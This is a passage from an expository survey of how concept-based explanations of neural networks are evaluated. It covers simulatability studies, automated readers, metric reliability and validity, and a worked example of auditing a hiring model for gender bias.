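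The methods do badly partly because SURF tests them on something they weren't designed to do. Most of them find the concepts for "zebra" using only pictures of zebras, but SURF also uses those concepts to predict the zebra score of a picture of a cab. Kumar and Ahuja themselves name this as a cause of the large errors. The test is fair for a claim about the whole model, but too strict for an explanation meant only to show what makes the network classify a zebra as a zebra.

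The perfect explanation has one concept per class, the direction that the last layer uses for that class. In effect, it explains the answer "zebra" by the presence of zebra, yet SURF gives it the best possible score. Adding a preference for few concepts would not help. Kumar and Ahuja recommend pairing SURF with an analysis of interpretability, and this example is a strong reason to do so. They also note that SURF covers only the final layer, where a weighted sum describes the network exactly.

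With more concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while several other methods barely improved. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although it had generally done better in an earlier deletion test.

### People as readers

In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Kumar and Ahuja still counted people's ability to reliably predict the model's output as part of faithfulness. Researchers call this property simulatability and test it directly. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input.

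Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both with 32 students, who gave 2,166 answers about classifiers of film reviews and incomes. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The explained examples were separate from the test inputs, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. The model got half of the test inputs wrong, so knowing the correct label didn't help.

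Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, none of them concept-based, by measuring how well students predicted a model's outputs. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. Explanations that cite a similar stored case raised accuracy by 10 points in counterfactual simulation, where students predict the model's output for an altered input. The other changes could have been due to chance. These two may be as well, because the study made 20 comparisons on overlapping data, and about one in 20 would pass its significance test by chance even if the explanations had no effect. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students predicted better with explanations they rated highly.

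Colin and colleagues ran a larger study with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants learned from five images at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps of the important pixels, and then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. The usefulness score is

$$\mathrm{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

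One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, predicted the classifier's output correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those without heatmaps, which gives a utility of 1.34. Three methods also helped significantly with a classifier of leaves, but none helped with one that often confused two species of fox. Methods that did well on a deletion test were not more useful to people, and may have been less useful.

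Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they only show which parts of an image affect the network's output. If the two species' ears differ, a bright spot on the ears doesn't show what about them matters. A concept such as "pointed ears" could supply this information, so the result is a reason to try concepts. But they also cite an experiment with synthetic data in which concept-based explanations did not help people find the features that biased a model.

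More recent results look better. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a concept discovery method for text classifiers, and reports how often people inferred the model's output from its explanations.

| Explanations | Beer reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

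Participants were also more confident with ECO-Concept. All four percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, so each may come from only 60 answers. If so, the difference for news (52 correct answers against 47) could easily be chance, though the difference for beer (59 against 50) probably isn't. Participants also used the explanations while making their predictions. If the concepts for a news article include "football, league, coach", a participant can guess that the model chose "sports" without learning anything about how it handles other articles. Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test for this reason.

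### Language models as readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead. A language model receives concept explanations and example predictions for a classifier, then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. *ConSim* claims to be the first work to apply simulatability to concept-based explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already asked people to guess a scene classifier's predictions from concepts, although those concepts came from labelled datasets.

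*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead researcher, raises serious doubts about the approach. It reproduced the broad ranking of methods but found that explanations changed the predictions very little. Half of the test inputs were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, a language model given only the task description and the class names scored above 70 per cent. It must have predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, perhaps because some texts mislead both models in the same way.

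The content of the concepts hardly affected the scores either. For a classifier that had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons by their biographies, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another gave the concept "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and marked it as evidence against the dentist class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped more when classes were hard to tell apart, as anger and annoyance are.

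*ConSim* had replaced the class names with numbered labels such as "Class 1" to prevent such shortcuts. Poché and colleagues defeated this with an explanation that uses the class names as concepts. It links "Class 0" to "surgeon", which reveals what the label means, so the language model can classify the biographies itself. This explanation outperformed every real method. It resembles the perfect explanation under SURF, whose only concept is the class itself.

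Poché and colleagues recommend using several language models as readers and including this baseline in every test with renamed classes. They also recommend testing with more of the classifier's mistakes, since these show how the classifier differs from a reader who simply solves the task.

### Predicting the model and making good decisions

Even a sound prediction test may not measure whether an explanation is useful. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, point out that simulatability involves people but not a realistic task. People who use a model's advice have to decide whether to follow it rather than predict what the model will output. The paper cites Buçinca and colleagues (2020), who found that explanations affect these two activities differently.

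By their standards, most datasets are unsuitable for studying such decisions. A suitable task must have a real application and realistic inputs, and it must be hard enough that people might want help. They also prefer tasks where mistakes have consequences. They recommend four of 53 datasets for explaining language-processing models. They reject short laptop reviews because people can judge the sentiment of 15 words without help, and the same objection applies to brief restaurant reviews.

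In their own study, people with legal or administrative training checked claims against confidentiality agreements with a model's help, under time pressure. Each condition had 35 to 40 participants. The model alone was more accurate than people using it. The gap was 10.7 F1 points when participants got feedback but no explanations. Highlighting important words reduced it to 9.6 points, and showing influential training examples reduced it to 10.0.

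Adding highlights did not make people better at catching the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people were right 27 per cent of the time with feedback alone and 15 per cent with both feedback and highlights. The drop could be noise, because the figure was 14 per cent in another condition with neither feedback nor explanations. But people can predict the model's answers without being able to catch its mistakes, since a person who always adopts the model's answer predicts it perfectly and catches none of its errors. The study did not include concept-based explanations, so it does not show whether they would do better.

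### When the correlation breaks

The most fundamental objection to this criterion is that an explanation can predict an output without identifying its cause. Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" when a photograph contains snow and "husky" otherwise, and that snow appears in 95 per cent of the wolf photographs and 5 per cent of the husky photographs. An explanation based only on the shape of the animal's face would predict the classifier's answer 95 per cent of the time, although the classifier ignores faces. If snow appeared in half of the photographs of each animal, the explanation's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent.

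The error raises the completeness score. If the network's representation contains enough information about the faces, the surrogate can recognise every animal correctly, while the classifier is right only 95 per cent of the time. Completeness is then (1 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or 1.11, even though the concept has no effect on the output.

Testing with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, as Hase and Bansal did, reveals the flaw in this explanation. The classifier's mistakes are wolves on grass and huskies on snow, and an explanation based on the face mispredicts its output on all of them. But the method works only because the face is correlated with the correct label. If pine trees appeared in exactly the pictures that contain snow, an explanation based on pine trees would predict every output, including the mistakes.

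Removing the trees from a picture and leaving the snow would expose the error. Supporters of the criterion can therefore propose testing predictions on changed inputs, as in counterfactual simulation. This partly solves the problem, but it again requires someone who can change one thing at a time. When the reader is a surrogate, the test is much the same as the error distance from the second section.

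For discovered concepts, Yeh and colleagues found a way to change the input without labels. They collected the text fragments closest to each of the four concepts in their film-review classifier and appended five of them to every test review. Before this change, the classifier's average output was 0.516, where higher is more positive.

| Concept | Frequent words | Average output after the change | Difference | Share of completeness |
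|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.103 | −0.413 | 0.280 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.364 | −0.152 | 0.306 |
| 3 | like, see, love | 0.594 | +0.078 | 0.174 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.678 | +0.162 | 0.141 |

All four concepts move the output in the direction their words suggest. But their order is 1, 4, 2, 3 by the size of the difference and 2, 1, 3, 4 by share of completeness, and the rank correlation between these orders is zero. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 has a large share because it detects mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. If so, the share measures how much a concept helps to predict the output, not how strongly it affects the output.

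The results of such tests also depend on which changes one tries. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One explanation gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for this rating. The changed version began "A teary film", but the explanation didn't cover inputs without "bittersweet". Only seven of 13 answers correctly predicted that the rating would become negative. The changed version also included "vibrant with devoid events", which no reviewer would write, so the problem of unrealistic inputs applies here too.

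Training can also make explanations more useful for predicting a model's response to one kind of change without helping much with others. Hase and Potts trained language models to write reasoning that would help a second model predict their answers to changed questions. When the change removed a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the training raised the second model's score by about 35 points. For more general changes, such as asking about a different entity, the gain was only about 2 points, though on a different scale. The improvement from training on hints in favour of an answer did not carry over to hints against one.

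## Trade-offs when choosing between methods

A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so choosing between methods often means accepting a weakness on one criterion to gain a strength on another. According to Kumar and Ahuja, simplifying an explanation so that people can understand it makes it a less accurate account of the model. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, describes a related trade-off in the discovery method MCD, which improves completeness but can produce explanations that people find hard to understand.

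### Two sources of concepts for the same images

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) scored two sources of concepts on five criteria, using 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public collections. The three concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One source was MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. The other was Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about the concepts.

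They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how each concept's score changed. Fidelity is how well a surrogate can predict these changes from which regions were blacked out. Faithfulness is the correlation between how much of the concept's evidence was blacked out and how much its score changed. For stability, they added a date or a hospital logo to the photograph and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations.

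The table shows averages over the four collections. Each cell gives MedSAM's result, then Qwen's, and 1 is the best possible value throughout.

| | Lesions | Vessels | Optic disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (weighted R²) | **0.89**, 0.47 | **0.77**, 0.40 | **0.85**, 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | **0.55**, 0.28 | 0.37, **0.61** | **0.44**, 0.27 |
| Stability, date added | 0.49, **0.99** | 0.68, **0.81** | **0.97**, 0.59 |
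| Stability, logo added | 0.42, **0.84** | 0.39, **0.78** | **0.83**, 0.49 |

MedSAM has higher fidelity for all three concepts, but Qwen is more faithful for vessels and more stable for both vessels and lesions. MedSAM leads on every row only for the optic disc. Each source's scores varied little between repeated runs, with standard deviations below 0.02, so the fifth criterion, consistency, barely distinguishes them.

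Mollapour and colleagues also say that MedSAM locates concepts better, meaning that the regions it relies on contain the concept. This holds for vessels, where it classified 72 and 92 per cent of the regions correctly on two of the collections, compared with 65 and 60 per cent for Qwen. Qwen's results on the other two collections are unusable because 22 of its 24 accuracy and F1 figures match values from the fidelity table to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. For lesions, MedSAM ranked relevant regions below irrelevant ones more often than not in all four collections.

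Ten photographs per collection is also a very small sample. More fundamentally, the experiment includes no diagnosis. It tests only whether the score for "vessels" responds to vessels, so a concept could pass all five tests even if it had no effect on a model's diagnosis.

### Whether the concept is in the picture

An explanation that names a concept, such as a white throat, is correct only if something in the model influences the output and that thing represents the named concept. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested the second condition in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, using about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

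The explanations came from a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. This model uses concept activation vectors to calculate a value for each concept from a trained network's representation, then predicts the species from a weighted sum of these values. A concept's contribution to a prediction is its value times its weight for that species.

The concept with the largest contribution was present in the picture only 49 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent when the model identified the bird correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, that concept was "white throat". When concepts were ranked by value alone, the top concept was present 84 per cent of the time, but this ranking is a worse measure of influence because a concept's value alone doesn't determine its effect on the prediction.

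Presence is also too strict a test when the *absence* of a concept is evidence. For example, if "white throat" has a value of −2 for a black-throated bird and a weight of −1.5 for the redstart, it contributes +3, so the missing white throat correctly raises the redstart's score. The test would still mark the concept as an error, although an explanation that lists only "white throat" would mislead most readers.

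To test location, Aysel and colleagues checked whether the region where a concept was most active contained the centre of the relevant body part. For the top concept, it did so 13 per cent of the time when the region covered a twelfth of the image and 59 per cent when it covered half. A randomly placed region would contain the centre about 8 and 50 per cent of the time, so the concepts were only slightly better than chance.

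The third measure uses cosine similarity to compare a concept's weights across all species with the annotators' labels, but this similarity can change sign without affecting the model's predictions. If three species all have black eyes, their labels are (1, 1, 1). With weights of (−0.5, −0.4, −0.6) for "black eyes", the similarity is −0.99. Adding 1 to each weight changes it to +0.99, but the model's probabilities stay the same because all three species' scores rise by the same amount. The reported similarity of −0.63 for black eyes therefore doesn't show that the model misunderstood the concept.

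Aysel and colleagues call their measures sanity checks and don't claim that they show how useful an explanation is. The term fits the presence and location measures. A method that fails these has probably given its concepts the wrong names, but a method that passes may still be wrong about the concepts' influence.

### Testing the criteria themselves

A criterion can thus be at fault, just as an explanation can. One way to test a criterion is to apply it to explanations of known quality, as in the check where a surrogate scored well with random concepts. Another is to check whether it is reliable and valid, two terms from the measurement theory that psychologists developed for tests of ability and personality. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms is reliable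 but not valid.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied both tests to 14 measures. They treat every concept as a function that assigns a number, its activation, to the model's internal representation *h*. For a concept with direction *v*, the activation is the product *v* · *h*. To measure faithfulness, they either take a tiny step along *v* or remove the concept with the smallest change that makes its activation zero:

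$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

If *h* is (3, 1) and *v* is (1, 1), the activation is 4 and the new representation is (1, −1), whose activation is 0. The faithfulness score is the average change in the model's output. Li and colleagues measure this change in four ways: the training loss, the divergence between the old and new probabilities, the score of the correct next word, and the score of the predicted next word. They left out divergence for the tiny step because it was too slow to compute, so there are seven measures in total.

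Readability is how easily a person can understand what a concept stands for. Four input-side measures calculate how similar the words that activate a concept most are, along with important words from their context. Two of these use how often the words occur together, and the other two use the distance or cosine similarity between their embeddings. Two more apply the embedding measures to the output side, using the words that become most likely when the concept is highly active. The last of the 14 measures is OpenAI's description score, in an older version than the one used for sparse autoencoders, with GPT-4 as the language model.

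The tests used 200 concepts from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were single neurons and half were features of a sparse autoencoder. Li and colleagues calculated each measure twice and correlated the results. They also split the text into ten batches and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which for *J* batches is

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(X_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(\sum_j X_j\big)}\right)$$

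where *X*ⱼ is the concepts' scores on batch *j*. Alpha is 1 if every batch gives the concepts the same scores and 0 if the batches are unrelated. Measures had to reach 0.9 on both tests.

| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Tiny step, measured by loss | The other six |
| Readability | Both co-occurrence measures, GPT-4 score | All four embedding measures |

The GPT-4 score failed because it changed too much between runs, and the other three failed because they varied too much between batches. The threshold of 0.9 is less demanding than it looks, because with ten batches of equal variance, alpha reaches it when the average correlation between two batches is only 0.47. Alpha also rises with the number of batches, so a measure that failed might pass with more text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

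To validate the readability measures, three people rated each concept from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed well, with Kendall correlations between 0.72 and 0.81. The table shows how closely the best measures tracked these ratings.

| Measure | Input readability, Pearson | Input readability, Kendall | Output readability, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 score | **0.70** | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity, input words | 0.68 | **0.56** | 0.18 |
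| Cosine similarity, output words | 0.16 | 0.17 | **0.75** |

Li and colleagues recommend cosine similarity as a cheap substitute for human ratings, which seems right for sorting through thousands of concepts. But the GPT-4 score they dropped tracks input readability just as well, despite its random error. Averaging several runs would reduce that error. If two runs correlated at 0.8, two averages of three runs each would correlate at about 0.92. The main objection to this score is therefore its price, since each run cost about $1 per concept.

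There are no human ratings or other reference to check the six remaining faithfulness measures against, so Li and colleagues check that the measures correlate with one another and not with readability. They report moderate agreement, averaging around 0.5. Part of this agreement comes from two pairs of near-duplicate measures, which differ only in whether they use the correct next word or the predicted one, and these are often the same word. Without those two pairs, the average is 0.40.

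Some pairs clearly fail the test. The two measures based on loss or divergence after removing the concept correlate at only 0.13 to 0.17 with the tiny-step measures, but at 0.27 and 0.30 with the readability of the input words, so it is doubtful that all six measure the same thing. This may be because a tiny step and a complete removal can have very different effects, as in the earlier sigmoid example.

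These measures can also give a correct explanation a low score, because they measure how important a concept is. The score rises with how much the output changes when one perturbs the concept, so an explanation that correctly reports that gender has no effect on a model would score zero.

When Li and colleagues compared methods, TCAV did better than the sparse autoencoder, which did better than single neurons. TCAV's score came from a single concept, harmful questions, for which they had labelled examples. The other two scores were averages over 100 randomly chosen concepts each. Comparing a hand-picked concept with random ones favours TCAV, so the result shows little about the methods in general.

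The results also held for other layers and for GPT-2, but other researchers do not seem to have published a direct replication. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, does cover the language-model score. It used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a description predicted a feature's activity. The model matched human judgements 97.3 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The match rate may overstate agreement if one answer was much more common than the other. Scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, so scores from newer judges may be more repeatable than GPT-4's were.

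Other recent papers are less reassuring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, a reliability problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, which threaten validity.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched features of image models to human-labelled concepts, then checked the matches on pairs of artificial images that differed in only one attribute. Changing a single attribute provides the outside reference that the six faithfulness measures lack. Larger dictionaries of features could make the agreement worse, and moderate sizes offered the best compromise.

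### Labels, access and cost

A method's requirements often rule it out before any criterion applies. TCAV, erasure and most discovery methods need the model's internal representation, which companies that sell access to a model rarely provide. A conventional concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for every training image, while the post-hoc version that Aysel and colleagues tested needs roughly 100 example images per concept. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but Li and colleagues had to process 11 billion activation vectors to train one for their small model. The training took about 13 hours on a single graphics card.

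Rewriting with a language model requires at least one call for each counterfactual. Gat and colleagues warn about the delay, the price and the privacy of data sent to an outside company. If each rewrite takes five seconds and they run one after another, a thousand take 83 minutes and a million take 58 days. Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to a thousand times faster, which would reduce the time for a million to 83 minutes at best.

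Matching also takes work, but most of it is done up front. The best version in that study needs a causal graph, a set of labelled texts, a model that predicts each concept, up to ten language-model rewrites of each training text, and an encoder trained for the concept being explained. Training T5 to do the rewriting requires pairs of hand-edited texts. This preparation is worthwhile when there are many inputs to explain.

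Access can also fail unexpectedly. Mollapour and colleagues wanted to include Gemini, but their many altered photographs appeared to trigger Google's safeguards against abuse. An audit that sends thousands of nearly identical CVs to a commercial model could have the same problem.

The table lists these requirements alongside the criteria on which researchers have tested each family of methods. A blank cell means that no study described so far tested that combination.

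| Family | Concept labels | Weights | Main cost | Effects | Order | Sensitivity | Stability | Predicting outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on concept labels | Yes | No | Labelling | Tested | | | Tested | Tested |
| Matching | Yes, or predicted | No | Pool of real inputs, often a trained encoder | Tested | Tested | By design | | |
| Language-model rewriting | Few or none | No | One call per counterfactual | Tested | Tested | By design | | |
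| Causal proxy | Yes | No | New network for each model | Tested | | | | |
| TCAV | Examples of each concept | Yes | Collecting examples | Tested | | Tested | Tested | |
| Erasure | Yes | Yes | Retraining, for CausaLM | Tested | Tested | | | |
| Concept discovery, ConceptSHAP | No | Yes | Naming the concepts | Tested | Tested | | | Tested |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Yes | Training and describing features | | | Tested | Tested | Tested |
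| The model's own explanation | No | No | Repeated answers | | Tested | | | Tested |

"By design" marks methods that always pass because they run the explained model on both texts. No family has test results for more than three of the five criteria. The methods that estimate effects most accurately, such as rewriting and matching, have no results for stability, and TCAV, the method most studied for stability, has none for order. The published scores for these two groups therefore measure different things.

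### Auditing a hiring model

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience. The auditor has 500 CVs with concept labels and can submit CVs to the model, but cannot access its weights. This rules out TCAV, erasure, sparse autoencoders and discovery methods that use the model's representation.

The question asks for a comparison, so the choice between the remaining methods depends on how closely each one's ordering of effects matches the reference. The average effects must be ordered by size, ignoring direction, because a bias towards either gender counts. The reference should be the direct effect because the question is about equally qualified applicants.

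The comparison also depends on the size of the change in experience. Suppose switching gender changes the chance of a recommendation by 6 percentage points, one more level of experience changes it by 4, and going from the lowest of four levels to the highest changes it by 12. Gender then has a larger effect than one level of experience but a smaller effect than the full range. The auditor should choose which change to use before seeing any results, because a choice made afterward could determine which factor appears to matter more.

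The auditor cannot rely on published rankings to choose a method, because rewriting and matching ranked in opposite order on CEBaB and LIBERTy. But 50 of the CVs are enough for a small benchmark. The auditor edits each of them by hand twice, once to change the gender and once to add a level of experience, and submits all 150 versions, including the originals, to the model to measure the effect of each edit. The auditor then compares each candidate method's estimates with the measured effects and uses the most accurate method to explain the remaining 450 CVs.

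Exact matching would leave many applicants without a match. If the labels cover race and age with three values each, education and experience with four each, and certificates with two, there are 288 combinations apart from gender. With equal numbers of men and women, only 250 CVs of the other gender are available for a match. Rewriting doesn't need matches, and 1,000 rewrites for 500 CVs are affordable. Rewriting also had the lowest error for GPT-4o on CVs in the results of Toker and colleagues.

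The other criteria set minimum conditions:

- **Size of the effects.** The estimated effects should be close to the measured ones on the hand-edited CVs. Otherwise a correct order may be luck.
- **Stability.** Suppose the difference between the two effects, 2 points in the example, varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 20. With 500 CVs, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.2 to 3.8 points, so gender does weigh more. With only the 50 hand-edited CVs, it is about −3.5 to 7.5, and the order remains open.
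- **Presence.** A second person should check that each edited CV expresses the new gender or level of experience and that nothing else has changed.
- **Sensitivity.** The auditor can train a small model to favour one gender and check that the method detects it.

An explanation doesn't have to predict a model's outputs well to answer a question about the model correctly. For example, if education mostly determines the model's recommendations, an explanation in terms of gender and experience will predict them badly but can still be correct.

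Now suppose a rejected applicant asks why the model turned her down. Average effects are no longer enough, so the most important criterion is how accurately a method estimates the effects on her own score. The simplest approach is to edit her CV and run the model again, which hardly requires the other 499 CVs. Suppose the model recommends applicants who score at least 50 and gave her 44. With a man's name and pronouns, she would score 47, with more experience 48, and with both 52. Neither change alone would have reversed the rejection, but together they would, so the auditor should also test them jointly. Trying several wordings of each edit would show whether a three-point difference is just due to phrasing.

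If the auditor is looking for concepts that nobody has thought of, the labels don't help directly. The first criterion is then how well the known concepts predict the model's outputs, because this shows how much of its behaviour they leave unexplained. The auditor can fit a surrogate to the labelled concepts and read the CVs on which it is most wrong. Many of these might mention a gap in employment, for example. The auditor can also use a discovery method to search the representation of a different, open model for features that predict the surrogate's remaining errors.

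Such a search will produce false leads. If the auditor tests 1,000 features at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will pass by chance. Searching in one half of the CVs and checking the candidates in the other half removes most of these. The remaining results are still only correlations, so the auditor then has to edit the gap out of some CVs and see whether the scores change. This test can confirm the finding, but the auditor needs the search first to know what to edit.

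### One score or several

A single combined score would make the results easier to report and would help someone who has to choose one method. When five results are reported separately, researchers can emphasise whichever criterion favours the method they prefer. A formula fixed in advance prevents that. Averaging also reduces noise when several measures track the same thing.

That last argument holds only if the measures track the same thing. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the correlations between faithfulness and readability were between 0 and 0.30, so a reader could infer little about either from a high average. Even the three distances used for CEBaB's error can give different explanations the lowest error, although they all compare the same predicted and measured effects.

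For the retinal photographs, whether MedSAM or Qwen ranks higher depends on which metrics are averaged. Averaging fidelity, faithfulness and stability with equal weights gives 0.64 for MedSAM and 0.55 for Qwen. But fidelity measures how well the surrogate imitates the concept scores, which is partly a property of the surrogate. Without fidelity, the averages are 0.54 for MedSAM and 0.57 for Qwen. Mollapour and colleagues argue against relying on a single aggregate score.

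An average also lets a strength on one criterion make up for a failure on another. The method that always returns 0.5 would get a higher average for its stability even if all its estimated effects were wrong. For the auditor, stability should not make up for a wrong answer about gender.

A combined score is defensible when its weights reflect the consequences of each kind of error. An employer that screens a million CVs might know the relative costs of a missed bias, a false alarm and computing time, and could choose the method with the lowest expected cost. Most users lack such figures. For them, it is better to reject the methods that fail a minimum condition, rank the rest by the criterion that fits their question, and publish the separate results so that people with different questions can re-rank the methods.
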